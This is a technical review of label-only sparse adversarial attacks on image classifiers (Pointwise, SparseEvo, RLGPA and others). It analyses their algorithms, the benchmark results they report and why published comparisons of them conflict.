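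We can compare five of the group sizes after 128,000 coordinates have been tried with each. If no resets were rejected, each group size would leave 38.5% of the pixels changed.

| Group size | Queries | Pixels still changed, measured | Groups rejected, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16,000 | 0.58 | 12% |
| 16 | 8,000 | 0.64 | 16% |
| 32 | 4,000 | 0.71 | 22% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 0.78 | 29% |
| 128 | 1,000 | 0.84 | 36% |

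For groups of 128, for example, a sparsity of 0.84 means that the attack had restored about 54% of the coordinates. It had tried 85% of them, so about 64% of the groups it tried had succeeded and it had rejected about 36%. The true rejection rates are probably slightly higher, because the measured sparsities are averages over images on which the attack progressed at different speeds.

By the same calculation, the attack with groups of 128 rejected about 20% of groups in the first 500 queries, about half in the next 500, and more than 98% between 1,000 and 20,000 queries. By then, nearly every random group contained too much that the target label depended on, and the attack could not try smaller groups.

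### How SparseEvo works

SparseEvo, which Vo and colleagues introduced in the same paper, represents each candidate image with a mask that has one bit per pixel. A 1 means the pixel takes all three colour values from the starting image, and a 0 means it keeps its original colour. Like Pointwise, SparseEvo never searches for new colours.

The attack starts with a mask that has a 1 wherever the two images differ. It then makes ten variants of this mask, called the population, by changing randomly chosen 1s to 0s in each. The number changed is 0.4% of the image's pixels, which is 200 on ImageNet and four on CIFAR-10. If a variant's image isn't adversarial, the attack picks 1s at random again.

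Each mask has a fitness score, and lower is better. The score is the L2 distance from the original if the image is adversarial and infinity if it isn't. The attack then repeats these steps until it runs out of queries:

1. Choose two masks at random, leaving out the one with the best score.
2. Mix them by taking each bit from one or the other with equal probability.
3. Combine the mixture with the best mask, keeping a 1 only where both have a 1.
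4. Mutate the result by changing a small random fraction of its 1s to 0s.
5. Build the image and send it to the model.
6. If the new mask scores better than the worst mask in the population, replace the worst mask with it.

The following example uses an image of eight pixels:

| Mask | Bits |
|---|---|
| Best | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 |
| First random choice | 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| Second random choice | 1 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 |
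| Mixture of the two random choices | 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 |
| Mixture combined with the best | 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 1 |
| After mutation | 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 0 |

The best mask had reset only the third pixel. The new one also resets the second, sixth and eighth, so one query tests three more resets together.

On CIFAR-10, the mutation rate is 4% for untargeted attacks and 1% for targeted ones. On ImageNet, it is 0.4% for untargeted attacks and 0.1% for targeted ones. Because the rate is a share of the remaining changes, mutation resets fewer pixels at a time as the attack progresses. In a targeted ImageNet attack, it resets about 50 pixels at a time at first, and about five once 5,000 changes remain.

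SparseEvo doesn't guarantee a single-reset minimal result. It picks pixels at random and stops when its query budget runs out, so it may never have tested some of the remaining changes individually. If 381 changed pixels remain and each query tries one at random, trying them all takes about 2,500 queries on average, even if none can be reset, whereas a Pointwise pass over whole pixels takes 381 queries. Running Pointwise on SparseEvo's output until a full pass resets no pixels would add the guarantee with relatively few extra queries.

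### SparseEvo compared with Pointwise

Vo and colleagues compared the two attacks against a ResNet-18 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images. The targeted tests used several target classes per image.

| Setting | Queries | Median sparsity, Pointwise | Median sparsity, SparseEvo | Success, Pointwise | Success, SparseEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 200 | 0.0078 | 0.0049 | 88.0% | 96.5% |
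| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 500 | 0.0078 | 0.0049 | 96.2% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 1,000 | 0.9612 | 0.0311 | 0.0% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 2,000 | 0.7863 | 0.0251 | 0.0% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 2,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0008 | 68.0% | 96.5% |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 5,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0008 | 77.0% | 99.0% |
| ImageNet, targeted | 10,000 | 0.9997 | 0.0511 | 0.0% | 48.5% |
| ImageNet, targeted | 20,000 | 0.9975 | 0.0076 | 0.0% | 99.1% |

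The results table in their paper omits the sparsity thresholds for success. The threshold for targeted attacks on ImageNet was probably 0.05, because at 10,000 queries the median sparsity was 0.0511 and slightly under half of the images met the threshold.

SparseEvo's lead over Pointwise is far larger in the targeted tests than in the untargeted ones. In the targeted tests on ImageNet, SparseEvo changed a median of about 380 pixels after 20,000 queries, while Pointwise had barely begun to restore whole pixels. In the untargeted tests, both attacks start from noise that has changed relatively few pixels, and their medians are close. SparseEvo changed about five pixels on CIFAR-10 and 40 on ImageNet, compared with eight and 60 for Pointwise. The success rates on ImageNet differ more, probably because Pointwise still had many changes left to test on the harder images.

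SparseEvo also did well against PGD₀, which uses the model's gradients. In targeted attacks, SparseEvo reached median sparsities of 0.0251 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0076 on ImageNet, compared with 0.0703 and 0.0061 for PGD₀. PGD₀ can miss sparser solutions because it runs a dense attack and repeatedly cuts the result down to a few pixels, so its results don't mark the limit of what an attack can achieve.

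### Vision transformers and adversarial training

On a vision transformer, SparseEvo had a higher success rate with 1,000 queries than Pointwise had with 5,000 in untargeted attacks, at every sparsity threshold. Vo and colleagues then used SparseEvo to compare the transformer with the ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet images. The table shows the share of images that withstood the attack:

| Attack and pixel limit | Queries | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
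|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 0.2% of pixels | 2,000 | 20% | 45% |
| Untargeted, 0.2% of pixels | 5,000 | 17% | 35% |
| Targeted, 2% of pixels | 10,000 | 66.8% | 20% |
| Targeted, 2% of pixels | 20,000 | 2.2% | 2.4% |

The transformer was harder to fool in the untargeted tests. In the targeted tests, it looked much weaker than the ResNet-50 at 10,000 queries, but the two were almost equal at 20,000. The gap at 10,000 queries therefore reflects how quickly SparseEvo progressed on each network, not how many pixels it eventually needed.

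SparseEvo's advantage over Pointwise was smallest on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist L∞ changes, which classified 83.87% of unaltered images correctly. In untargeted attacks, the two methods had similar success rates at 200 queries, but SparseEvo had a higher one by 500. The paper doesn't explain why the rates were similar at first.

### Where the improvement comes from

Vo and colleagues give four reasons why SparseEvo outperforms Pointwise: it evolves many candidates while Pointwise is greedy, it searches over pixels instead of coordinates, it works better on large images, and it keeps improving good solutions while Pointwise picks at random. They didn't test these reasons separately, but their results and pseudocode can be used to estimate how much each one matters.

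Resetting whole pixels accounts for part of the lead, since the attack no longer has to wait until it has reached all three coordinates of a pixel. The paper also attributes Pointwise's trouble with large images to this wait, so two of the four reasons are largely the same.

Resetting whole pixels can also give a sparser final result, even without a query limit. Suppose two pixels are changed, each of their six coordinates contributes 0.4 towards the wrong label, and the total must exceed 1.05 for the attack to succeed. An attack can reset one whole pixel before it has to stop, at a total of 1.2, while one that resets single coordinates stops at the same total with three coordinates still changed. If it resets them in random order, those three belong to the same pixel only 10% of the time, so both pixels usually stay changed. This may be why Pointwise stopped at eight pixels on CIFAR-10 while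 SparseEvo reached five, although Zhou and colleagues got the opposite ranking when they reran that comparison.

In targeted attacks, grouping is essential. Some rough figures for ImageNet after 20,000 queries show how far each change could take Pointwise:

| Method | Pixels still changed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Single coordinates | 1.00 | measured |
| Single whole pixels | 0.60 at best | calculated |
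| Groups of 8 coordinates | 0.35 | measured |
| As many coordinates restored, but in whole pixels | 0.13 | calculated |
| SparseEvo | 0.01 | measured |

The 0.13 comes from reversing the cubic formula. With groups of 8, the attack had restored about 87% of coordinates, but many of these were in pixels that still had another coordinate changed. The calculation assumes that whole-pixel groups would fail no more often.

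SparseEvo's shrinking groups could explain most of the remaining gap. If nearly all of its progress comes from mutation, each successful query in a targeted ImageNet attack removes 0.1% of the remaining changes. About 29% of the queries must then have succeeded for the mean sparsity to fall from 0.63 at 1,000 queries to 0.08 at 8,000. That rate is fairly close to the ideal of 37% from the formula for group size. Pointwise with groups of 128 succeeded on less than 2% of its queries after the first 1,000.

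### How much evolution adds

The evolutionary part seems to matter much less in targeted attacks. In the published pseudocode, a new mask keeps every reset in the best mask, and mutation can add more. If it does, the new image has a lower L2 distance, so it becomes the new best whenever it is adversarial.

After nine such successes, the new masks have replaced all of the original ones except the original best. Every mask in the population is then either the current best or an earlier best, and the current best already includes all of their resets. Mixing two earlier masks and combining the result with the best one therefore gives the best mask again. Only mutation now has any effect, so the attack becomes grouped Pointwise with whole pixels and shrinking groups. It resets a random group of pixels in its best image and keeps the result if it is still adversarial.

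Before then, recombination can add only the resets in the nine other starting masks. On ImageNet, that is at most 1,800 pixels, or 3.6% of the image. In a targeted attack, mutation could reset that many pixels in about 37 successful queries. Recombination may matter more in untargeted attacks, where the starting noise has changed fewer pixels, so 1,800 resets could be a large share of them.

SparseEvo is greedy in the same sense as Pointwise, because it never brings back a change that its best mask has removed. Both attacks build on their best image so far and choose the next resets at random. They therefore differ less than the paper's contrast between a greedy attack and an evolutionary one suggests.

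The paper's tests on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images fit this account fairly well. Increasing the population from 10 to as many as 50 made little difference, while the mutation rate mattered more. Combining three random masks worked less well than combining the best mask with two random ones, but this shows only that building on the best mask helps. The paper did not test mutation alone.

Vo and colleagues say that L2 distance worked better than L1 as the fitness score. Under the paper's pseudocode, the choice should hardly matter, because removing changes lowers both distances. Their program may differ from the pseudocode, or L2's advantage may have come from the choice of the first best mask.

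Results from Zhou and colleagues also suggest that an attack does not need evolution. One version of their attack resets groups of about 0.2% of the remaining coordinates and keeps each reset that works. It first tries the groups whose coordinates did best in earlier tests, but it has no population and no learned planner. After 2,000 queries in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, it left a median of 25.5 coordinates changed, a sparsity of 0.0083. SparseEvo's sparsity was 0.0181 in their separate comparison of attacks. The two tests may not have used the same images, so the exact gap is uncertain.

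In their tests, keeping the same groups throughout the full version of their attack, instead of rebuilding them, raised the median number of changed coordinates from 24.5 to 128. With fixed groups, one indispensable coordinate can prevent the attack from ever resetting the others in its group.

Researchers could measure the effect of evolution directly by running SparseEvo with and without recombination, using the same starting images, mutation rates and query budgets.

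### Trying to make HopSkipJump sparse

After every round, Vo and colleagues trimmed the changes made by the dense attack HopSkipJump. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) designed this attack for L2 and L∞ distance in *HopSkipJumpAttack*.

HopSkipJump estimates a gradient from labels alone. It starts with an image at the decision boundary, makes many copies with small random changes and checks which ones are adversarial. If u₁ to u_B are the random directions, the estimate is

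(1/B) × (φ₁u₁ + φ₂u₂ + … + φ_Bu_B),

where φ is 1 if the copy is adversarial and −1 if it isn't. The average points roughly in the direction that makes the image more securely adversarial. The attack takes a step that way and then uses a binary search to move back towards the original until it reaches the boundary again.

The sparse version, L0-HopSkipJump, adds a second binary search to each round. It sorts the pixels by how much they have changed and looks for the smallest number k that it can keep while restoring the others. The search takes about ten queries for an image of 32 by 32 pixels. The next round starts from the partly restored image.

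This failed because each new round changes the whole image again. Vo and colleagues also blame the extra searching it requires. On the same pairs of CIFAR-10 images, SparseEvo was changing only 2.5% of the pixels after 2,000 queries.

Trimming is probably even harder because each round of HopSkipJump ends right at the boundary, where many small changes together are only just enough to produce the target label. Restoring even a modest number of pixels can then lose that label. SparseEvo and Pointwise start targeted attacks from a real image of the target class, so they can usually reset thousands of pixels without losing the label.

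The trimming may also be flawed. The paper describes the attack as keeping the k pixels that differ least from the original, but to find the closest image with only k changed pixels, it should keep those that differ most. If only the description is wrong, the experiment is a fair test of the idea. If the program did keep the smallest changes, it discarded the ones most likely to matter, and a corrected version might do better.

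## Learned reset schedules and why published comparisons disagree

SparseEvo resets fewer pixels at a time as it progresses, but it picks them at random. RLGPA, the attack by Zhou and colleagues, is designed to choose both the size of each group and the order in which groups are tested. Like Pointwise, it undoes any reset that stops the image from being adversarial. A small neural network, the planner, learns which way of grouping works best at each stage of the attack.

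Given enough queries, RLGPA reached lower sparsities than Pointwise and SparseEvo in these tests, but the figures for the two older attacks conflict with those Vo and colleagues published in 2022. In untargeted attacks, Pointwise even had better medians than SparseEvo.

### How RLGPA forms its groups

RLGPA starts from an adversarial image and repeats these steps until it runs out of queries:

1. The planner picks one of seven actions, each of which combines an ordering rule with a group size.
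2. The attack divides all the coordinates that are still changed into groups of that size.
3. It tests up to 32 groups in order, with one query each, and keeps or undoes each group's resets.
4. It records how many changes it removed, so that the planner can learn from the result, and discards the groups.

| Ordering rule | Groups it tests first | Group sizes, as a share of the remaining changes |
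|---|---|---|
| Primary | Those with the smallest changes | 0.4% or 0.2% |
| Safe | Those with the largest average change | 0.4%, 0.2% or 0.1% |
| Memory | Those whose coordinates have the best record in earlier tests | 0.2% or 0.1% |

If all 150,528 coordinates of an ImageNet picture are changed, a group of 0.2% of the changed coordinates contains 302. With 10,000 changes left, it contains 20, and with 500 or fewer it contains one. From then on, an attack that uses this group size differs from Pointwise only in the order in which it visits coordinates.

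The Memory rule favours the coordinates that have been in the fewest rejected groups. It gives each coordinate a score of (a + 1)/(a + r + 2), where a is the number of accepted groups that included the coordinate and r is the number of rejected ones. A coordinate in an accepted group returns to its original value and leaves the list, so a is zero for every coordinate that is still changed, and the score simplifies to 1/(r + 2).

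The planner receives 56 numbers that describe the state of the attack, such as the share of changes left, the remaining budget and the success of recent actions, but it does not receive the image. It uses these numbers to estimate how much progress each action will bring in the long run. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to keep learning. It keeps what it has learned from one image to the next.

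### How much the planner helps

Zhou and colleagues tested parts of RLGPA separately in 100 targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, with the same starting images and 2,000 queries per image. An attack counted as successful if at most 1% of the coordinates, or 30, were still changed.

| Version | Median coordinates changed | Mean | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack with learned planner | 24.5 | 35.6 | 59% |
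| Always Memory with 0.2% groups | 25.5 | 33.7 | 57% |
| Preset schedule of actions | 30.5 | 33.5 | 50% |
| Untrained planner | 122.5 | 112.3 | 21% |
| Learned planner, but groups never rebuilt | 128 | 336.6 | 21% |

Rebuilding the groups makes a large difference, but learning adds little to a good fixed rule. The full attack did not do significantly better than always using Memory (p = 0.85), and its mean was slightly worse. The comparison used a hundred images, which is too few to rule out a small advantage from learning.

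Training the planner on 40 images reduced the median number of changed coordinates on 20 other images from 165 to 23. But an untrained planner is a weak baseline because it can keep choosing the same bad action. Choosing actions at random gave a mean of 38.0, far closer to the trained planner's 35.6 than to the untrained planner's 112.3. Much of what the planner learns may therefore be to avoid its worst actions.

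The planner does not help an attacker who has only one image, because it must learn from several. When the researchers reset it before each image, the median was 122.5, the same as with no training. The fixed Memory rule needs no training.

These tests all used CIFAR-10, where the groups soon shrink to single coordinates. On ImageNet, a typical targeted run still had about 510 changed coordinates after 20,000 queries, so 0.2% groups contained more than one coordinate for almost the whole run. Planning might matter more on ImageNet, but the paper includes no comparison of the planner with fixed rules there.

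### Why Primary and Safe get stuck

In the tests of ordering rules described earlier, Primary and Safe left far more changes than Memory did. This may be because, under the published procedure, both rules can keep testing the same coordinates and never reach the rest. Suppose 200 changes remain, each group is a single coordinate, and the attack can't currently reset any of the 32 smallest changes. Primary tests those 32, fails every time and sorts the list again. The order hasn't changed, so it tests the same 32 again and never reaches the other 168. Safe can get stuck on the 32 largest changes in the same way.

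Memory avoids getting stuck on the same coordinates because each failure lowers a coordinate's score, so the attack moves on to others. Pointwise avoids this too, because it goes through its whole list before retesting anything. Zhou and colleagues didn't combine their shrinking groups with Pointwise's plain random order, so their results don't show whether Memory is better than that combination.

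### Comparison with Pointwise and SparseEvo

The main comparison used 100 CIFAR-10 images and 200 ImageNet images for each type of attack, with a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50. Each cell gives the median sparsity, then the success rate. An attack succeeds if its sparsity is at most 0.05 on CIFAR-10 or 0.01 on ImageNet.

| Setting | Queries | Pointwise | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 200 | 0.0059 (91%) | 0.0215 (85%) | 0.0033 (93%) |
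| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 500 | 0.0059 (96%) | 0.0215 (86%) | 0.0026 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 1,000 | 0.4224 (0%) | 0.0210 (90%) | 0.0869 (24%) |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 2,000 | 0.2236 (11%) | 0.0181 (95%) | 0.0085 (99%) |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 2,000 | 0.0024 (68%) | 0.0026 (87%) | 0.0004 (96%) |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 5,000 | 0.0016 (80%) | 0.0023 (87.5%) | 0.0004 (99.5%) |
| ImageNet, targeted | 10,000 | 0.7464 (0%) | 0.0275 (20%) | 0.0116 (45.5%) |
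| ImageNet, targeted | 20,000 | 0.6564 (0%) | 0.0070 (71.5%) | 0.0034 (88.5%) |

RLGPA has the lowest median in every row except targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 queries, where it succeeded on 24% of images and SparseEvo on 90%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the planner was still learning, but the group sizes alone could explain most of this gap. Starting with all 3,072 coordinates changed, and even if every reset succeeds, RLGPA needs about 1,060 queries to get below the 5% threshold with 0.2% groups and about 580 with 0.4% groups. SparseEvo resets 1% of the remaining pixels at a time in this setting, so it reaches the threshold sooner.

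The formula for group size from the previous section also suggests that RLGPA's groups are too small for CIFAR-10. If m of the remaining changes are indispensable, the best group contains about 1/m of all remaining changes. Using the final number of changes as a rough estimate of m, the best group size is about 4% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on ImageNet. In the researchers' tests, raising the group size from the default 0.2% to 1% did no harm on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it left a sparsity of about 0.020 after 20,000 queries instead of 0.003.

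The size of RLGPA's lead depends heavily on the threshold. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 queries, its success rate at a threshold of 0.05 is 99%, compared with 95% for SparseEvo. At 0.01, the rates are 61% and 25%.

### How counting coordinates favours RLGPA

Zhou and colleagues calculate sparsity from changed coordinates, while Vo and colleagues count changed pixels. The two measures agree for SparseEvo in a targeted attack, because SparseEvo keeps or resets a pixel's three colour values together. RLGPA can reset one colour value and leave the others changed, so its sparsity may be up to three times higher when counted in pixels.

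The table converts the final medians to pixels. For RLGPA, the lower number applies if the changed coordinates fill whole pixels, and the higher one if each coordinate belongs to a different pixel.

| Setting | Queries | RLGPA, coordinates | RLGPA, pixels | SparseEvo, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 500 | 8 | 3 to 8 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 2,000 | 26 | 9 to 26 | 18.5 |
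| ImageNet, untargeted | 5,000 | about 60 | 20 to 60 | about 115 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 20,000 | about 510 | 170 to 510 | about 350 |

RLGPA's lead in untargeted attacks holds whether we count coordinates or pixels, at least against the SparseEvo results in the same paper. In targeted attacks, SparseEvo may have changed fewer pixels. It would have if RLGPA's 26 coordinates on CIFAR-10 were scattered at random, because nearly all of them would be in different pixels. They may well cluster in a few influential pixels, but the paper gives no pixel counts.

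The 0.01 threshold has the same problem. On CIFAR-10 it allows 30 coordinates, which could be 30 different pixels for RLGPA but only 10 for SparseEvo.

### The two papers rank Pointwise and SparseEvo differently

The next table compares the untargeted results in the two papers. It includes PGD₀, the gradient-based attack, because it had no query limit in either paper.

| Images | Attack | Median, Vo and colleagues | Median, Zhou and colleagues | Success, Vo and colleagues | Success, Zhou and colleagues |
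|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 500 queries | Pointwise | 0.0078 | 0.0059 | 96.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 500 queries | SparseEvo | 0.0049 | 0.0215 | 99.2% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD₀ | 0.0059 | 0.0068 | 99.8% | 100% |
| ImageNet, 5,000 queries | Pointwise | 0.0012 | 0.0016 | 77.0% | 80.0% |
| ImageNet, 5,000 queries | SparseEvo | 0.0008 | 0.0023 | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| ImageNet | PGD₀ | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 100% | 100% |

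On CIFAR-10, the earlier paper reports a better median and success rate for SparseEvo than for Pointwise, while the later paper reports the opposite. On ImageNet, the ranking by median also reverses between the papers, but SparseEvo has the higher success rate in both. In the later paper, Pointwise does well on a typical ImageNet image but probably runs out of queries on the harder ones.

Part of the conflict comes from whether sparsity is counted in pixels or coordinates. On CIFAR-10, changing eight pixels gives a sparsity of 0.0078. If those pixels contain 18 changed coordinates, the sparsity in coordinates is 0.0059. Pointwise could therefore have produced exactly the same images in both studies. On ImageNet, the difference in counting might even account for the reversal. Pointwise's 0.0016 is about 240 coordinates, which could belong to 80 to 240 pixels, while SparseEvo's 0.0023 is at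 least 115 pixels.

But counting coordinates instead of pixels can't explain why SparseEvo did so much worse in the later paper, where it changed at least 22 pixels on CIFAR-10, up from about five. The share of coordinates changed in an image is never higher than the share of pixels changed, so switching to coordinates could not have raised the figure.

Differences in the images or networks are also unlikely causes. The earlier study used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and the later one used 100. Even if SparseEvo had to change 22 or more pixels in a quarter of all images, the chance that a random sample of 100 would contain at least 50 such images is less than one in a million. Harder images or a more robust network should also have made PGD₀ perform worse, but its medians barely differ between the papers.

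Thresholds don't affect medians, so they can't have reversed them, but they do make success rates hard to compare. In targeted attacks on ImageNet with 20,000 queries, SparseEvo's median sparsity was similar in both papers (0.0076 in the earlier one and 0.0070 in the later one). Its success rate dropped from 99.1% to 71.5%, most likely because the later paper used a stricter threshold.

### Starting images may explain SparseEvo's results

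SparseEvo did worse in the later paper than in the earlier one only in untargeted attacks. Its medians in targeted attacks were at least as good, so the program can't have been completely broken. The two types of attack differ mainly in their starting images and mutation rates.

Vo and colleagues started their untargeted attacks from salt-and-pepper noise, which they found more effective than the alternatives. Zhou and colleagues say they used the same starting images when they tested RLGPA's parts, but they don't say how they made the starting images for Pointwise and SparseEvo.

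One possibility is that SparseEvo started from images in which every pixel was changed, such as photographs of other classes or images with faint noise everywhere. Many of those changes would be weak, so the attack would have to keep more of them. This would also explain why SparseEvo changed more pixels in untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 (22) than in targeted ones (18.5), even though untargeted attacks should be easier. At the published mutation rate, going from 1,024 changed pixels to 22 takes about 94 successful queries, which fits within the budget of 200. On ImageNet, nearly three quarters of the first 2,000 queries would have had to succeed, which is a lot but not impossible.

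Pointwise can't have started from such images, because 200 single resets can't reduce 3,072 changes to 18. If this explanation is right, Pointwise started from much easier images than SparseEvo did in the comparison. That remains a guess until someone reruns both attacks from the same images.

Rounding is another possible cause, but only if the researchers used different settings from the published ones. SparseEvo's published mutation rate for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 is 4%, and 4% of 24 pixels is less than one pixel. A program that rounds down would stop mutating at 24 pixels, close to the reported 22. This would also explain why the median didn't improve between 200 and 500 queries. But at the 1% rate for targeted attacks, the same program would stop at 99 pixels, and SparseEvo reached 18.5.

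### Pointwise results that single resets can't reach

The later paper's targeted results for Pointwise raise a different problem because they are too good. The table compares them with the lowest sparsity that single resets can reach from a fully changed image.

| Images | Queries | Lowest possible sparsity | Reported median |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.674 | 0.4224 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 0.349 | 0.2236 |
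| ImageNet | 10,000 | 0.934 | 0.7464 |
| ImageNet | 20,000 | 0.867 | 0.6564 |

Starting images that already shared many values with the originals could explain the CIFAR-10 figures, but not the ImageNet ones. Between 10,000 and 20,000 queries, single resets can lower an image's sparsity by at most 10,000/150,528, or 0.066, whatever the starting image was. The median over the same images can't fall by more than that either, but the reported median fell by 0.090.

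The attack must therefore have reset more than one coordinate in some queries, unless the two medians cover different images or the query count is incomplete. Resetting one whole pixel per query would be enough to explain the drop of 0.090. But from a fully changed image, that can't get below 0.80 in 10,000 queries, so it would explain the 0.7464 only if at least 5% of the pixels already matched at the start. Resetting groups larger than a pixel would explain both figures.

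Neither Foolbox nor Huawei's MindArmour resets groups. Zhou and colleagues don't name the program they used for Pointwise or give its settings. They published the source code for RLGPA, so anyone trying to reproduce the figures could start there.

These errors favour Pointwise, so they don't weaken the claim that RLGPA beats it in targeted attacks. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image has been changed, resetting them one at a time takes at least 2,919 queries to get below the 5% threshold. With a budget of 2,000 queries, the original Pointwise attack would have had a success rate of 0% instead of the reported 11%.

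## Whether Pointwise is a good baseline

Researchers run a baseline next to a new attack to show how much the new one improves on what already exists. The case for using Pointwise this way rests on four claims:

- It gets the same information as its rivals.
- It has the same goal, which is to change few pixels.
- It is simple, and anyone can download it.
- It is strong enough that beating it means something.

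The claims about information, goal and simplicity mostly hold when Pointwise is compared with other decision-based sparse attacks on image classifiers. Pointwise is a strong baseline for untargeted attacks on small images, but in targeted attacks on large images it runs out of queries before trying most of the resets.

### The same information

The three levels of access give an attacker very different amounts of information. For a 224 by 224 pixel photograph and a model with 1,000 classes, one query returns either a single class name or 1,000 scores, while one backward pass returns 150,528 numbers.

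Sparse-RS, the score-based attack from the section on robustness, shows how much this can matter. *Sparse-RS* reports that untargeted attacks allowed to change 150 pixels fooled a VGG network on every ImageNet photograph, with an average of 171 queries and a median of 25. If Pointwise starts from noise that changes 1% of the coordinates, its first pass alone takes about 1,500 queries. Sparse-RS can measure whether a swap shrinks the margin and Pointwise can't, so the difference in queries doesn't show that Sparse-RS has a better search method. Zhou and colleagues leave score-based attacks out of their query comparisons for this reason.

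Label-only attackers have one advantage in targeted attacks, because they start from a picture of the target class. Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2024) point out in *BruSLeAttack* that targeted decision-based attacks need this picture. Their own score-based attack instead copies pixels from an image of random colours into the original and learns from earlier swaps which pixels matter most.

Query counts for gradient-based attacks are even harder to compare. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025) counts each forward pass and each backward pass as a separate query, so 1,000 steps of its attack use 2,000 queries. *SegPAR* counts a whole step as one query, so the same run would use 1,000. Neither rule adjusts for the extra information that a gradient gives the attacker compared with a label.

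Comparisons across these settings are fair only when Pointwise is the baseline for a score-based attack, because anyone who can read the scores also knows the label and could run Pointwise instead. A score-based attack that can't beat Pointwise makes poor use of the scores, as CornerSearch seemed to do on the ABS digit classifier.

Like Pointwise, the label-only attack SignFlip has done well against attacks that use more information. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) compared SignFlip with two attacks that could also see the top label's score. In targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries, SignFlip mostly outperformed both.

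### What stronger attacks still show

Attacks with more access to the model can still show how sparse an adversarial perturbation can be, however hard it is to find. Zhou and colleagues include two gradient-based attacks, PGD₀ and σ-zero, for this purpose.

σ-zero gets around the problem that the L0 distance has no useful gradient. It replaces the count of changed coordinates with a smooth approximation in which a change of size δ contributes

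δ² / (δ² + 0.001).

An unchanged coordinate contributes 0 to the sum, a change of 0.01 contributes about 0.09, and a change of 0.5 contributes 0.996. Gradient descent can lower this sum while keeping the image misclassified. After each step, the attack sets changes below a threshold to exactly zero. It raises the threshold while the image is adversarial and lowers it otherwise.

The table shows the median sparsity in coordinates from Zhou and colleagues' tests, using the largest query budget for the two label-only attacks:

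| Setting | σ-zero (gradients) | PGD₀ (gradients) | RLGPA (labels) | Pointwise (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.0013 | 0.0068 | 0.0026 | 0.0059 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 0.0036 | 0.0156 | 0.0085 | 0.2236 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 0.0016 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 0.0009 | 0.0037 | 0.0034 | 0.6564 |

The choice of reference attack changes how good Pointwise looks. In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, Pointwise changed 18 coordinates, which belong to at least six pixels, while σ-zero changed only four coordinates, and so at most four pixels. Comparing Pointwise only with PGD₀ could hide this room for improvement, because Pointwise did slightly better than PGD₀.

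Zhou and colleagues describe RLGPA's sparsity as comparable to that of both gradient-based attacks. This is true of PGD₀, but σ-zero's results are two to four times sparser. (For the targeted rows, they had to extend σ-zero themselves, because its designers built it for untargeted attacks.)

Vo and colleagues used PGD₀ as an "ideal case baseline" when they tested SparseEvo in 2022, but that label no longer fits, because an attack that doesn't use gradients has outperformed PGD₀. With a limit of 50 pixels on ImageNet, *Sparse-RS* reports error rates of 87.0% and 81.2% for PGD₀ on two networks, and 98.2% and 95.8% for its own gradient-free attack.

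### The same goal

Dense attacks such as HopSkipJump, like Pointwise, use only the classifier's predicted labels, but they minimise L2 or L∞ distance. The result of comparing them with Pointwise would therefore depend mostly on which distance the researchers measured. SparseEvo and RLGPA are better comparisons because they also minimise the number of changes.

Sparse attacks can have different objectives. Pointwise tries to make as few changes as possible, while Sparse-RS searches for any adversarial image within a preset limit on the number of changed pixels. One Pointwise run per image is therefore enough to plot the success rate at every pixel limit, whereas Sparse-RS needs a new run for each limit.

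Cinà and colleagues faced this problem when they compared σ-zero with attacks that work to a fixed limit. They ran those attacks at each limit and let σ-zero stop as soon as it got below the same limit. This would work for Pointwise too. If the limit is 24 changes and Pointwise reaches it after 300 queries, its query count for that limit is 300, even if it could have gone on to remove more changes.

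The goal also depends on whether "few changes" means few pixels or few coordinates. *Sparse-RS* treats these as separate problems whose results can't be compared directly. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist L2 changes, its error rate was 85.7% with 24 pixels and 63.4% with 24 coordinates. A study that counts pixels for one attack and coordinates for another could therefore show a large lead that comes only from the difference in counting.

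### Simple and public

Pointwise has no model to train and, in its basic form, no settings to tune, which is useful in a baseline. If a more complicated attack can't beat it, the added complexity probably isn't justified.

Pointwise owes some of its reputation to Foolbox, the library that made it public. In the *Foolbox* paper, Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) call Pointwise "the most effective decision-based adversarial attack to minimize the L0-norm". They give no measurements to support the claim, and all three helped to invent the attack. The sentence probably comes from a later revision of the paper, since the text also cites work from 2018.

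The claim was probably true at the time, but Pointwise had few competitors. The paper lists eight decision-based attacks. Apart from Pointwise and an option for testing ready-made images, they are the Boundary Attack, three kinds of random noise, blurring and contrast reduction. Of these six, only salt-and-pepper noise can leave most pixels unchanged, and Pointwise had easily beaten it in Schott and colleagues' tests. Vo and colleagues believed that Pointwise was the first decision-based sparse attack.

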